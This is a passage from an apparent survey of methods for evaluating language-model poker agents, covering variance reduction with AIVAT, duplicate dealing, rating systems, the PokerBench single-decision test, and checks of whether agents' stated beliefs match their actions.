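The full method reduced the spread about threefold, so a match needs about a tenth as many hands for the same precision. The value function in this experiment came from a very simplified version of poker that did not distinguish between most card situations. DeepStack's own estimates were much better, and Moravčík and colleagues used them to reduce the spread by 85%. The program's win rate barely changed, from 49.2 to 48.6 bb/100, but it was now more than 20 standard errors from zero. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) likewise links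 better value estimates to a lower spread.

### When nobody knows the model's probabilities

A language-model agent normally returns one action, without the probabilities of the alternatives. An evaluator could estimate them by asking for the same decision many times, but each repeat takes about as much computation as a real decision.

In matches against GTO Wizard AI, the platform has its own program's strategy, so it can correct for luck in the cards and in the program's random choices, and average over the program's possible hole cards. Luck in the language model's own choices remains. When two language models play each other, an evaluator can correct only for the cards, which helps much less. This reduced the spread of results by 18% in Burch and colleagues' experiment. In the Pluribus data, Kim and Sandholm report that an existing card-only method reduced the standard error only from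 8.8 to 8.5 bb/100, while Brown and Sandholm, who knew their program's probabilities, reduced it to 2.5.

Estimates of the saving in hands on the GTO Wizard platform vary. Provost and colleagues cite the threefold cut in spread, which means a tenth as many hands are needed. The PokerSkill paper puts the saving at about thirtyfold, which would make 5,000 hands as informative as 150,000 unadjusted ones. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, calculated the reduction in variance separately for 15 configurations of the PokerSkill agent, over 71,439 hands in total. Variance fell by a factor of 24 to 86, with a median of 54.

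The variation depends partly on how closely an agent's play matches the assumptions of the value function. Burch and colleagues tested this in Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game with one private card each and one shared card. When both players used the strategy the value function was derived from, knowing just one player's strategy reduced the spread by 99.8%. When one of them called or raised at random, the reduction was between 48% and 75%, depending on whose strategy the evaluator knew. An erratic language model may therefore benefit less from AIVAT, and it also plays more large pots. Provost and colleagues played 5,000 hands with each model, but their margins range from 3 bb/100 for the best model to 25.6 for GPT-4.

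They describe these margins as the standard deviation of the match. If each is one standard error, a 95% margin would be about twice as large. Their top two models scored −16.0 ± 3.0 and −17.8 ± 3.7. The difference is 1.8 with an error of 4.8, which is too uncertain to show which model is better.

The proof that AIVAT is unbiased also requires the evaluator to choose the value function before seeing the results, a condition that is easy to break. When Kim and Sandholm instead tuned a value function to the Pluribus hands, all 14 players (Pluribus and 13 professionals) appeared to win more than 200 bb/100, which is impossible in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. With other tunings, they could make any given player appear to have won or to have lost, in either case with overwhelming statistical significance. They stress that Brown and Sandholm's original analysis was correct.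 But readers of an adjusted result need to know where its value function came from.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

An evaluator who pays for every hand would like to stop once the result is clear. An ordinary 95% confidence interval isn't reliable for this, because its 5% error rate assumes that the evaluator checks the result only once, after a number of hands fixed in advance. Checking repeatedly raises the chance of mistaking luck for skill.

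Li and colleagues used a simulation to measure how often repeated checking leads to a false result. They shifted real adjusted results so that the true win rate was exactly zero, then drew 2,000 simulated matches of up to 5,000 hands from them. An imaginary evaluator checked the interval after every hand from the 30th onwards and stopped as soon as the interval excluded zero. The evaluator wrongly declared a winner or loser in 61% of the matches, typically after about 59 hands.

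AV-AIVAT, the "anytime-valid" version of AIVAT, replaces the ordinary interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one after each hand, that has a 95% probability of all containing the true value. The evaluator can then check the result after every hand and stop at any time. The intervals are wider than ordinary ones, by a factor of about 1.6 after 5,000 hands with the paper's settings. The value function may also improve during the match, provided that it learns only from hands before the one it is correcting. In Leduc hold'em, this learning removed over three quarters of the difference in variance between a fixed value function and an ideal one.

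Unadjusted results needed a median of 74 times as many hands as adjusted ones to reach a precision of ±1 big blind per hand, or ±100 bb/100. That margin is twice the gap between the best language model in Provost and colleagues' test and a program that always folds. The method's ability to detect a real edge is more relevant. When Li and colleagues added an edge of 10 bb/100 to their simulated matches, the confidence sequence detected it within 5,000 hands 81% of the time, usually after about 960 hands. It always detected an edge of 20 bb/100.

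The method has two forms, and the efficient one is only approximate. Its guarantee holds in the limit of very many hands. In the zero-edge simulation, it gave a false result in 10.4% of matches, about twice the intended rate.

The exact form has a different weakness. It requires a limit B on how far one result can lie from zero, and after t hands its margin cannot be smaller than

4B ln(40)/t

at the 95% level. With stacks of 200 big blinds, an unadjusted result cannot exceed 200, and 237 of the 71,439 hands reached that limit. At B = 200, a margin of ±5 bb/100 takes at least 59,000 hands, however well AIVAT removes the luck. With the exact form, adjustment reduced the number of hands by a factor of only 1.37. Even this comparison is not a strict guarantee, because nobody has proved that an adjusted hold'em result must stay within 200. Li and colleagues did prove a limit for Leduc hold'em.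 All their evidence comes from two-player games, and they say that larger tables need separate work.

### Replaying the same cards

Duplicate dealing evens out the luck of the cards by having two language models play the same deal from both sides. Suppose model A gets aces against model B's kings and wins 60 big blinds. The evaluator then swaps the cards and seats, and B wins 80 with the aces. A has lost 20 over the two hands, and because each model held the aces once, the comparison doesn't depend on who was dealt them. The method requires no value function and no knowledge of either model's probabilities.

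The saving depends on how strongly the two results offset each other. If r is the correlation between A's results in the two hands, the variance of their average is

σ²(1 + r)/2.

If both models played identically and made no random choices, the correlation r between one model's results in the two hands would be −1, and all the luck would cancel. At r = 0, the two hands reduce the effect of luck no more than two unrelated hands would. At r = −0.5, duplicate dealing halves the number of hands needed for the same precision.

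The luck cancels less once play diverges. If A goes all-in with the aces before the flop but B makes a small raise, the same five shared cards may decide a huge pot in one hand and a small one in the other, or not appear at all because somebody has folded. Memory can widen the difference. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues have each pair of models play episodes of 100 hands, with each sequence of cards played twice and the seats swapped. Within an episode, the models can read a record of every earlier hand, including both players' hole cards. By the fiftieth hand, the records from the two episodes differ, so the models may play the same cards differently.

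Each pair in Game Arena plays 20,000 hands, made up of 10,000 deals played from both sides. With a σ of 13, the standard error would be 9.2 bb/100 if the hands were independent. If r were −0.5, duplicate dealing would reduce it to 6.5 bb/100. This is still more than a strong professional's win rate, so even a match this long can only establish large differences between two models.

With more players, swapping seats takes more than two replays. Ten players can sit in 362,880 different orders around a table. Vals AI used ten seeds, each of which fixes the shuffles for a 100-hand game, and played each seed with ten random seatings. These 100 games give every model a mix of good and bad cards and positions, but so few seatings balance them only roughly. When testing a new model, Vals AI also reuses a fifth of its seeds and gives the new model the same cards as the old one it replaces, which allows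 a direct comparison.

### Hands that are not independent

The formula 100σ/√n assumes that hands are independent, but hands in the same episode are not if the players remember earlier ones. For example, a model that wrongly decides early that its opponent never bluffs may lose money for the rest of the episode. Hands in Vals AI's games are also linked because stacks carry over, and a model that loses all its chips plays no more hands in that game.

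If any two hands in a 100-hand episode have a correlation of r, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + 99r. A correlation of only 0.01 almost doubles the variance, so 20,000 hands give an estimate no more precise than about 10,000 independent hands would.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues deal with this by resampling whole episodes, using the block bootstrap. With 200 episodes, for example, a computer draws 200 at random, allowing repeats, calculates their win rate, and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of these win rates forms the interval. Because each episode stays whole, the interval reflects any connection between hands in the same episode. The two halves of a duplicate pair should also stay together, since they share cards. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a check of this kind on the ratings in a later version of Game Arena.

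### Turning results into a ranking

The simplest scores are chips won and, for comparing matches of different lengths, big blinds won per 100 hands (bb/100). Both depend on the opponents. Suppose A wins 100 bb/100 from a weak model C but loses 10 to B, while B wins 40 from C. A averages +45 and B averages +25, so A ranks first even though B beats both A and C.

Vals AI uses TrueSkill, a Microsoft rating system that can handle games with many players. It represents each model's skill as a bell curve with a mean and an uncertainty. After each game, it raises the means of models that finished higher than expected, lowers the others, and usually reduces the uncertainty. The finishing order depends on final chip counts and, for models that went broke, on how long they lasted. On Vals AI's scale, a new model starts at 1,000 with an uncertainty of 333. A cautious version of the rating subtracts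 the uncertainty from the mean, so a model can't rank highly after a few lucky games.

Bradley–Terry ratings use results between pairs. Each model has a strength γ, and the probability that model i beats model j is

γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ).

The evaluator finds the strengths that best fit all the results, then converts each strength γ to the Elo scale used in chess as 400 log₁₀ γ plus a constant. A 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used these ratings for chess but kept bb/100 for poker. Plomecka and colleagues wanted one ranking across ten games with incompatible scores, so they recorded each 100-hand poker episode only as a win, draw or loss.

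This reduction discards the size of the win, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose A and B play ten episodes:

| Episodes | Winner | Margin in each | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | A | 20 big blinds | +140 |
| 3 | B | 100 big blinds | −300 |

Over 1,000 hands, A lost 160 big blinds, or 16 bb/100. But A won seven of the ten episodes, so a Bradley–Terry fit to episode wins and losses alone puts A 147 Elo points above B. A poker player could easily produce this pattern by stealing many small pots and occasionally losing a very large one. Game Arena prompts models to maximise expected value in poker, and by that standard B played better.

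Counting only wins also uses the hands less efficiently than measuring chips won. With a σ of 13, the result of a 100-hand episode has a standard deviation of 130 big blinds. A model with a true edge of 10 bb/100, twice a strong professional's win rate, would win only about 53% of episodes, an advantage of just 21 Elo points. Without duplicate dealing, detecting this edge at the 95% level would take about 65,000 hands using chip totals and about 102,000 using win counts. However, counting wins prevents one enormous pot from dominating the result.

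### Deciding which matches to play

Since hands are expensive, evaluators try to play the most informative matches. Vals AI gives each possible opponent for a new model an information score, which is higher when the two models' ratings are uncertain and close together. It then draws opponents at random from the 20 with the highest scores, favouring those that score higher. A new model plays at least 50 games.

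Plomecka and colleagues built a scheduler that reduces the number of episodes for pairs whose order already seems clear. It refits the Bradley–Terry ratings every few minutes and estimates the confidence q that the higher-rated model of each pair is really the stronger. It divides the difference between the two ratings by its standard error and converts the answer to a probability. Up to q = 0.95, the pair keeps its full target of T episodes. Above that, the target becomes

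T(1 − x³), where x = 20(q − 0.95),

rounded down. With T = 100, as in poker, the target falls to 78 episodes at q = 0.98, 48 at 0.99 and 0 at 1. If the pair has already played 60 episodes when q reaches 0.98, the scheduler requests 18 more. The target applies separately to each order of seats, so a pair can play up to 200 episodes, or 20,000 hands.

Among 28 models, this avoided 60.4% of the poker episodes that a full schedule would have required, saving about $1.6 million. Poker still accounted for 72.5% of spending across all ten games. Pairs of models played an average of 79 episodes of poker, compared with 12 of chess, partly because chess had a lower target.

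The scheduler checks the results repeatedly, a practice that produced many false findings in the AV-AIVAT simulation. A lucky run can make a pair look settled and stop play before further episodes correct the error. Play resumes if confidence later falls, and Plomecka and colleagues treat q as a guide for scheduling, not a calibrated probability. In their simulated tournaments, the order was correct for 99.87% of the pairs with q above 0.95. They compared the scheduler with a complete set of matches in only one real game, chess, where luck plays a much smaller part than in poker.

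## Tests of single decisions with a known answer

Researchers can avoid most of the luck in poker by testing single decisions instead of playing hands out. They show a language model one situation, ask for an action, and compare it with the action a solver recommends. The score then depends only on the model's answers and on which situations the researchers chose.

### Opening hands in 2023

*Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 Good Poker Players?* (Gupta, 2023) is an early study of this kind. It covers the first decision at a nine-player table, when everyone before the model has folded. Combining 169 kinds of starting hand with eight positions gives 1,352 questions. Gupta put each question to ChatGPT ten times and to GPT-4 five times, took each model's most common answer, and compared it with the charts that serious players memorise.

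Both models played more hands from later positions, as they should, but ChatGPT folded too much and GPT-4 raised too much. On the button, a player should fold about half of all hands, according to the charts. GPT-4 raised 90% of hands there when Gupta asked it to play GTO, and fewer without that instruction. When Gupta wrote the lower card first ("4As" for an ace and a four of the same suit), ChatGPT's play became erratic, and it folded hands as good as ace-queen suited.

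These results come from two models that are now obsolete. They also concern the easiest decision in poker, and Gupta expected the models to do worse later in the hand.

### How PokerBench works

*PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to all four betting rounds. The test has 11,000 situations, 1,000 before the flop and 10,000 after it, from six-player games with stacks of 100 big blinds. The pre-flop answers come from GTO Wizard and the post-flop answers from a solver called WASM-Postflop.

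One question in the published *PokerBench* data describes the following hand. A player raises to 2 big blinds before the flop and the big blind calls. The flop is the king of spades, seven of hearts and two of diamonds, and both check. The turn is the jack of clubs. The big blind checks, the first player bets 5, and the big blind raises to 14. The river is the seven of clubs, and the pot is 32. The first player holds a pair of eights and may check or bet 24, and the correct answer is to check.

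To choose the situations, Zhuang and colleagues limited pre-flop betting to two raises. They sorted flops into 11 types, such as one high card with two low, unconnected cards, and drew equally from each. They picked turn cards with different effects, such as completing a possible flush or leaving it incomplete. They then kept only hands with which the solver takes one action more than half the time, and used that action as the label.

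The correct answers were also balanced so that folds, calls and checks each make up a quarter of the test, and bets and raises together make up the last quarter. Without this balancing, a model that always folded would have scored close to 90%, because most correct decisions in ordinary play are folds. A program with no poker knowledge can still score 50% by checking whenever it can and folding whenever it faces a bet, since it gets every check and every fold right.

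The test has two scores. Action accuracy counts the right type of action, and exact match also requires the right bet size. The models that had no poker training saw five solved examples before each question. These are the results, in per cent:

| Model | Action, pre-flop | Action, post-flop | Action, all 11,000 | Exact match, all 11,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 66.5 | 62.7 | 63.0 | 52.4 |
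| Llama-3 70B | 54.4 | 45.4 | 46.2 | 35.2 |
| Llama-2 70B | 55.9 | 41.1 | 42.5 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 45.5 | 34.2 | 35.2 | 20.8 |
| Llama-3 8B | 49.3 | 31.3 | 32.9 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3 8B, fine-tuned | 82.3 | 79.1 | 79.4 | 76.8 |
| Llama-2 7B, fine-tuned | 80.3 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 76.8 |
| Gemma 2B, fine-tuned | 73.1 | 52.9 | 54.8 | 43.5 |
| Check if possible, otherwise fold | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

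The last two columns weight every situation equally, whereas the paper's own totals, such as GPT-4's exact match of 53.55%, give the 1,000 pre-flop situations nearly half the weight.

Among the models without poker training, only GPT-4 beat the check-or-fold program overall. Zhuang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, a small model, by training it further on 110,000 solved situations, and its score rose from 33% to 79%. The gap between the model's two scores also shrank from 16 points to under 3, probably because it had learned the few bet sizes the solver uses.

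### Newer models

The PokerBench scores are old, and every model in the table is several generations behind. A Stanford course project, Sattiraju, in *Evaluating LLMs as Poker Players*, reran the full test in 2026 on seven other models, this time without solved examples:

| Model | Action accuracy (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.9 | 52.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.3 | 53.9 |
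| Llama-3.3 70B | 51.5 | 46.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.8 | 39.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 43.8 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.0 | 26.5 |

The rerun gives little idea of how the best models of late 2026 would score, and it does not show a lack of progress since GPT-4. Most of the seven are small or cheap models, and Sonnet 4.6 had only 2,000 tokens for its reasoning, which may explain why it did worse than the smaller Haiku. GPT-4 also had the solved examples to help it.

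Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, tested stronger models on their own set of situations. They asked eight configurations of GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models to give a probability for each action, and compared these with the solver's. The model's most likely action matched the solver's 57.2% of the time. More reasoning didn't clearly help. GPT-5.5 came closest to the solver's probabilities on its low reasoning setting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on high than on low. The percentage isn't comparable with a PokerBench score, because Wang and colleagues chose hands that the solver plays differently from other hands in the same situation, and the chosen hands are probably harder.

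### What the format does well

With 11,000 independent questions, a score of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.9 points. The 50,000-hand matches described below would take roughly 100,000 queries per player, assuming two decisions a hand. Developers can therefore run a single-decision test repeatedly while they train a model, and Zhuang and colleagues built their test mainly for this purpose.

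Such a test also shows where a model goes wrong. When Sattiraju grouped the questions by their correct answer, Qwen2.5-7B scored highest of the seven models on calls and lowest on everything else, because it called too often. Maugin and Cazenave (2025), in *SpinGPT*, trained a Llama model on Maugin's own professional hands and grouped its decisions in a similar way. The model folded 94% of the time when Maugin had folded, but it checked a quarter of the time when he had bet. It bet too rarely, which a win rate would not have revealed.

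### Whether a better score wins more chips

Zhuang and colleagues saved copies of Llama-3 8B at three points during fine-tuning and had them play each other heads-up, 50,000 hands per pair. Under the paper's own weighting, the copies' action accuracies were 61%, 70% and 81%.

| Match | Winner's margin (bb/100) |
|---|---|
| 81% against 70% | 24.8 |
| 81% against 61% | 50.9 |
| 70% against 61% | 35.0 |

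The copy with the better score won every match. If one hand's result has a standard deviation of 13 big blinds, the standard error of the win rate is about 6 bb/100, so luck is unlikely to explain the results. But all three players came from a single training run and learned from the same solver's answers, so the matches are good evidence that the score tracks progress within one project and much weaker evidence that it can rank unrelated models.

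The best copy then played 1,000 hands against GPT-4, which had scored far lower, and lost by 22.2 bb/100. The standard error for that many hands is about 41 bb/100, so the result alone means little. The hand records are more informative, and show that GPT-4 often made a "donk bet", a bet into the player who made the last raise before the flop. Solvers seldom make this bet, so the training data hardly included it. GPT-4 made it in 15 of 60 chances and won all 15 hands.

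### A single label for a mixed strategy

In one example from Wang and colleagues, the small blind holds the ten of diamonds and nine of clubs on a flop of eight, six and five. The small blind has bet and the big blind has raised. The solver calls 63% of the time, raises 37% and never folds, partly because a seven would complete the best possible straight. GPT-5.5 gave folding a probability of 88%.

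The solver calls most often here, but it raises more than a third of the time. An equilibrium player mixes two actions only when they have the same expected value, so raising does as well as calling against an equilibrium opponent, while folding gives up a profitable hand. A test with one correct label would mark both raising and folding as wrong. Wang and colleagues instead measure the gap between the model's probability and the solver's for each action, then average the gaps. By this measure, always calling would be 0.25 away from the solver, always raising 0.42, and always folding 0.67. GPT-5.5's answer was 0.585 away.

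A model can even get a perfect score with a bad strategy. In the earlier example, a bettor with 12 strong hands and 36 weak ones should make a pot-sized bluff with 6 of the weak ones. If all weak hands are alike, the bettor should check each of them five times in six, so every weak hand passes PokerBench's 50% filter with the label "check". A model that got every answer right would never bluff, and it would win 12 pots where the equilibrium player wins 18. In real poker, solver strategies usually bluff more often with some weak hands than with others, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Conversely, a player who mixed actions in exactly the right proportions would get some answers wrong. Maugin and Cazenave likewise note that no model could match all of a professional's actions, because professionals mix too.

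### Mistakes that differ in cost

An accuracy score counts each wrong decision as one mistake, however many chips it loses. Fay's call on the turn was worth −0.02 chips by her pot odds, so the wrong choice there would hardly have mattered. If she had folded her flush to a river bet, she would have given up a pot of at least 51 chips.

Whole strategies with the same score can differ just as much. A program that checks when it can and otherwise calls scores 50% on PokerBench, the same as the one that folds. Provost and colleagues found that against GTO Wizard AI, the folding program lost 65 bb/100 and the calling program lost 241. GPT-4 lost 136, more than twice as much as the folding program, despite scoring 13 points higher on PokerBench.

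A test could instead measure EV loss, which is the EV of the best action minus the EV of the chosen one. PokerBench doesn't publish the EV of each action, so Sattiraju left this for later work. The blogger weyxie measured EV loss in *Game-theoretic reasoning scales in general and with test-time compute*, but only in a single river situation.

Small losses at each decision don't prove that a strategy is hard to exploit, so *RSD-Poker* (2026) distinguishes regret at individual decisions from the result of a search for the best response to the whole strategy. *Teaching AI Agent to Play Poker Strategically Through Preference Optimization* (Polasa, Kraiduang and colleagues, 2026) compares small models, and its results suggest that the two kinds of measure can rank models differently. Qwen3-0.6B matched the reference action, taken from Pluribus's play, in 56% of six-player pre-flop decisions, while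 SmallThinker matched it in 16%. In Kuhn poker, however, Qwen3 was more exploitable (0.75) than both SmallThinker (0.33) and random play (0.46). The two measurements come from different games, which may account for part of the reversal.

### Situations outside the test

Provost and colleagues, who are promoting a rival test, object that PokerBench uses hand-picked situations and doesn't cover the full range of the game. The donk-bet results support their objection, because the fine-tuned model did well on the selected situations but badly on donk bets, which the selection had nearly excluded. PokerBench also leaves out pots with three or more raises before the flop and all hands for which the solver has no majority action, which are often the hardest to play.

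SpinGPT had a similar problem with stack sizes. Its first version matched Maugin's exact action 80% of the time in tournaments that start with 25 big blinds. It lost heavily to the program Slumbot with 200 big blinds because it kept going all-in as if its stack were short. Maugin and Cazenave replaced those all-ins with smaller bets, and the model then won by 13.4 ± 12.9 bb/100 over 30,000 hands.

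A player's own mistakes also create unfamiliar situations. In Gupta's study, GPT-4 raised 90% of hands on the button, where the charts recommend playing about 50%. It should therefore have folded at least four in nine of the hands it raised, and in a real game it would have had to play them on the flop. A solver would usually have folded those hands before the flop, so a test built from its play contains few questions about them.

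Misreading cards can do similar damage. Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 mistook suited hands for unsuited ones, or the reverse, about 2% of the time. It usually did so before the flop and then carried the mistake through the hand. In a single-decision test, the same mistake affects only one answer. Live play against a solver shows its full effect, and scoring every decision against a computed belief can help trace the cause.

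### No adaptation and no memory

Each PokerBench question is independent of the others, and its answer assumes that the opponent plays like a solver. A model taking the test has no earlier hands to learn from, whereas a person who had lost to a dozen donk bets would start to suspect that some were bluffs.

The scoring would also penalise a model that adapted correctly to its opponent. Suppose the solver folds a certain hand 60% of the time against a pot-sized river bet, because a third of an equilibrium player's bets there are bluffs. If half of this opponent's bets are bluffs, calling wins half the pre-bet pot on average, but the label is still "fold".

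Tests of single decisions also cannot show whether a model benefits from remembering its opponents. In Singla and colleagues' tournaments, memory that persisted between games helped GPT, hurt Kimi and made no difference to Claude.

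## Tests of what an agent believes and whether it acts on it

A player who makes a bad call may have misjudged the opponent's cards, or may have judged them correctly and then chosen badly. Scoring only the action can't distinguish these two errors. For example, when GPT-5.5 leaned heavily towards folding a hand that the solver never folds, it may have overestimated the opponent's range or miscalculated the value of a call.

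To tell these causes apart, researchers also ask the model for its belief, meaning the probability it gives to each hand the opponent might hold. Suspicion-Agent (2023), an early agent that stated beliefs, prompted GPT-4 to reason about its opponent's mind while playing Leduc hold'em. According to Dai and colleagues, Suspicion-Agent did better than programs that had learned by playing against themselves, but worse than CFR+, a faster version of CFR. It wrote its beliefs in ordinary prose. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) points out that its builders counted the chips it won but did not check its beliefs against a correct answer.

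### Scoring a belief and an action

Checking an agent's belief requires a game small enough for a computer to work out the correct belief. In Kuhn poker, one such game, two players each put in one chip and get one card from a deck of three, such as a jack, a queen and a king. There is one round of betting, with a single bet of one chip allowed, and the higher card wins if nobody folds.

Leduc hold'em has six cards, two of each rank, and each player gets one. After a round of betting, a shared card is dealt face up and a second round follows. A player whose card pairs the shared card beats any unpaired hand.

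Suppose Fay holds the queen in Kuhn poker and checks, and Dev bets. Dev has the jack or the king, which were equally likely before he acted. At equilibrium he always bets the king here and bets the jack a third of the time, so the probability that he has the king is

1/(1 + 1/3) = 75%.

Total variation distance measures how far a stated belief is from the correct one. It adds up the differences in probability for each card and halves the sum. If Fay ignored the bet and still gave each card 50%, her error would be

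½(|0.50 − 0.75| + |0.50 − 0.25|) = 0.25.

The distance is the amount of probability she would have to move from the jack to the king. It is 0 for identical beliefs and 1 for beliefs that have no card in common.

The test next compares Fay's action with her own belief. The pot holds 3 chips and a call costs 1. If she thinks the two cards are equally likely, she should expect a call to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 chip on average, so folding would contradict her belief. With the correct belief, the expected gain from calling is 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0, the same as folding, so either action fits. An agent could act sensibly on a wrong belief or ignore a correct one, so a test has to score whether the belief is correct separately from whether the action fits it.

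### What three small models believed and did

Kingston and colleagues ran this test on Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral Nemo, three freely available models with 12 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than frontier models have. The models played Kuhn and Leduc poker and three other games with hidden information: Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bids; Liar's Dice; and Dark Hex, a board game in which players can't see each other's stones.

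Each model played every game against each of four opponents. One always bet, one had learned by playing against itself, one followed the equilibrium strategy, and one computed the best response to an equilibrium player. In Goofspiel and Dark Hex, the last opponent used a fixed strategy instead. Ten runs of 1,000 hands per match-up produced about 1.2 million decisions by the models, which had no memory of earlier hands. At each decision, the model gave an action and then, in response to a separate query, a probability for each possibility of what the opponent might be hiding.

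Kingston and colleagues compared the stated belief with the one that Bayes' rule gives against an equilibrium opponent. They withheld most belief scores from Goofspiel and Dark Hex, usually because the models had seen too few different situations, so these averages come mainly from the two poker games and Liar's Dice:

| | Qwen | Mistral | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the stated belief | 0.250 | 0.288 | 0.283 |
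| Error if every possibility gets the same probability | 0.353 | 0.342 | 0.349 |
| Error of a correct first belief that never changes | 0.175 | 0.167 | 0.180 |
| Probability put on actions that fit the stated belief | 0.528 | 0.431 | 0.390 |
| The same for random actions | 0.376 | 0.375 | 0.361 |

The models' beliefs were better than a uniform guess but worse than those of an imaginary player who starts each hand with the correct belief and never revises it. That player has an unfair advantage at the first decision, where its belief is correct by construction. At later decisions, where the comparison is fairer, the models' error was between 0.420 and 0.428, and the unrevised belief's error was between 0.417 and 0.491. Only Qwen did better than an agent that ignored the new bets, and it did not do so in Kuhn poker.

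Some of the mistakes came from failing to rule out impossible cards rather than from misjudging the opponent. If Fay holds a king in Leduc and the shared card is the other king, Dev cannot have one. The prompt explained this rule, but the models often gave the impossible rank some probability. In Leduc, 5% to 10% of their answers were wrong about which cards were possible, and nearly all of these came from this situation. The format example in the prompt showed three non-zero probabilities, which may have encouraged the mistake.

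The models' actions fitted their stated beliefs only slightly more often than random actions would have, by 15 percentage points for Qwen, 6 for Mistral and 3 for OLMo. Random actions fit often because many decisions offer only two options. In Liar's Dice, which offers up to 12, random actions would fit about 13% of the time. Qwen's fitted 44% of the time and OLMo's 9%.

An action that contradicts a model's belief doesn't necessarily lose many chips. The models' actions were within 0.01 chips of the best one 87% of the time in Leduc and 80% of the time in Kuhn poker, assuming equilibrium play afterwards. More accurate beliefs also didn't reliably make the models' actions more consistent with them. Qwen's actions fitted its beliefs more often when those beliefs were less accurate in Kuhn poker, but more often when they were more accurate in Leduc.

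### Actions that never change

A model that does the same thing with every card isn't acting on a belief about anything. Kingston and colleagues therefore checked whether each model changed its action when its options and seat stayed the same but its cards or the betting history differed. In 38 match-ups, the model faced such differences and the equilibrium strategy's preferred action changed with them. The model's action never changed in 10 of these match-ups, changed only at some decisions in 20, and changed wherever it could in 8.

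Nine of those 10 match-ups were in poker. OLMo played every card the same way in Kuhn poker against all four opponents, and Mistral did so in Leduc. When the researchers reversed the order of the actions in the prompt, Mistral still chose the same action at all 177 Leduc decisions they compared, so it wasn't picking whichever action was listed first.

If a model always bets, any agreement between its bets and its beliefs is a coincidence. The researchers therefore also analysed separately the match-ups in which the action was unresponsive at fewer than half of the decisions. In these, agreement was 19 points above chance for Qwen, 17 above for Mistral and 4 below for OLMo. Qwen and Mistral did act on their stated beliefs to some extent, although Mistral's figure comes from only four match-ups.

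All these results come from runs at a temperature of 0, where a model always gives its most likely reply. At 0.2, which adds a little randomness, the number of match-ups with a single unchanging action fell from 16 to 5. The 16 include six in which the equilibrium strategy's preferred action didn't change either. OLMo's play in Kuhn poker was no longer constant. With an earlier version of the prompt, Mistral was the model that never changed its action in Kuhn poker, while OLMo usually responded to its cards. Constant play therefore depends on the prompt and the temperature as well as the model. The belief errors and the fit between beliefs and actions hardly changed with temperature.

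### What memory changed

Kingston and colleagues then gave the models two kinds of memory, first a one-line running summary of the match, then that summary plus a transcript of recent hands. In 13 of the 15 pairs of model and game, the model's play was uniform enough at the start for memory to make a difference. Memory made play more varied in nine of those 13 pairs and slightly less varied in one. With the transcript, the share of Leduc decisions at which Mistral always took the same action fell from 100% to 17%.

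This doesn't prove that the models learned anything from earlier hands. A longer prompt might disturb a fixed habit regardless of the prompt's content, and the researchers did not run a control with a prompt of the same length but no history. At a temperature of 0.2, memory made play more varied in only four of the 15 pairs.

Memory did not improve the models' beliefs. With the transcript, the average error rose to about 0.30 for Qwen, 0.34 for OLMo and 0.36 for Mistral. Part of the rise may come from the scoring. Memory made play varied enough for more Goofspiel and Dark Hex match-ups to count, and the models' Goofspiel beliefs had been poor from the start. The models' actions fit their beliefs less closely with the summary, but the fit recovered with the transcript.

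The researchers also looked for adaptation to the opponent by comparing the first 1,000 hands with the next 1,000, and found no clear sign of it. But this comparison could hardly have detected any. When they tried it on a program designed to adapt, the program learned so quickly that the two halves of the match looked almost the same. In Kuhn poker against the always-bet opponent, its winnings rose from 0.14 chips per hand in the first hundred hands to 0.34 afterwards.

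### Two questions, two answers

The mismatch is hard to interpret mainly because the model chose its action in one call and stated its belief in a later call that did not include the action. The two prompts also differed. The belief prompt told the model to assume an opponent nobody could exploit, while the action prompt described no opponent. A model might state a belief about a perfect player and then act against one it expected to bluff too much, and its answers would disagree even if both were reasonable. Kingston and colleagues therefore describe the result as an inconsistency between two outputs and make no claim about what the model believed internally. They plan to repeat the test with matching prompts.

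The score also depends on which answer is treated as correct. If Dev in the earlier example were the opponent that always bets, the bet would give no information about Dev's card, and Fay would be right to give the jack and the king 50% each. The scoring would still count this as an error of 0.25. That is fair to a model that follows the belief prompt, but it would penalise one that had used its memory to work out how its opponent really plays.

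### Reading beliefs from inside the model

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for the belief in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, instead of relying on a second answer. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, whose activations can be inspected. The models played a three-player version of Kuhn poker with 20 cards, up to three betting rounds and 100 chips per player.

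Language-model agents played 2,000 hands, and the researchers saved the activations from just before an agent chose each action. They trained a linear probe on 65% of the hands to predict an opponent's card. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, so it can pick out information they already contain but can do little further computation. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this to work. It argues that if a model carries a belief about the hidden state in order to predict what comes next, its predictions should be a linear function of that belief.

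On hands held out for testing, the probe identified the opponent's card more accurately than the models did when asked directly. Probes were also more accurate than the models' answers for three of the four things the researchers tested in other games. The exception was a secret word in a party game, for which they had to use a cruder probe.

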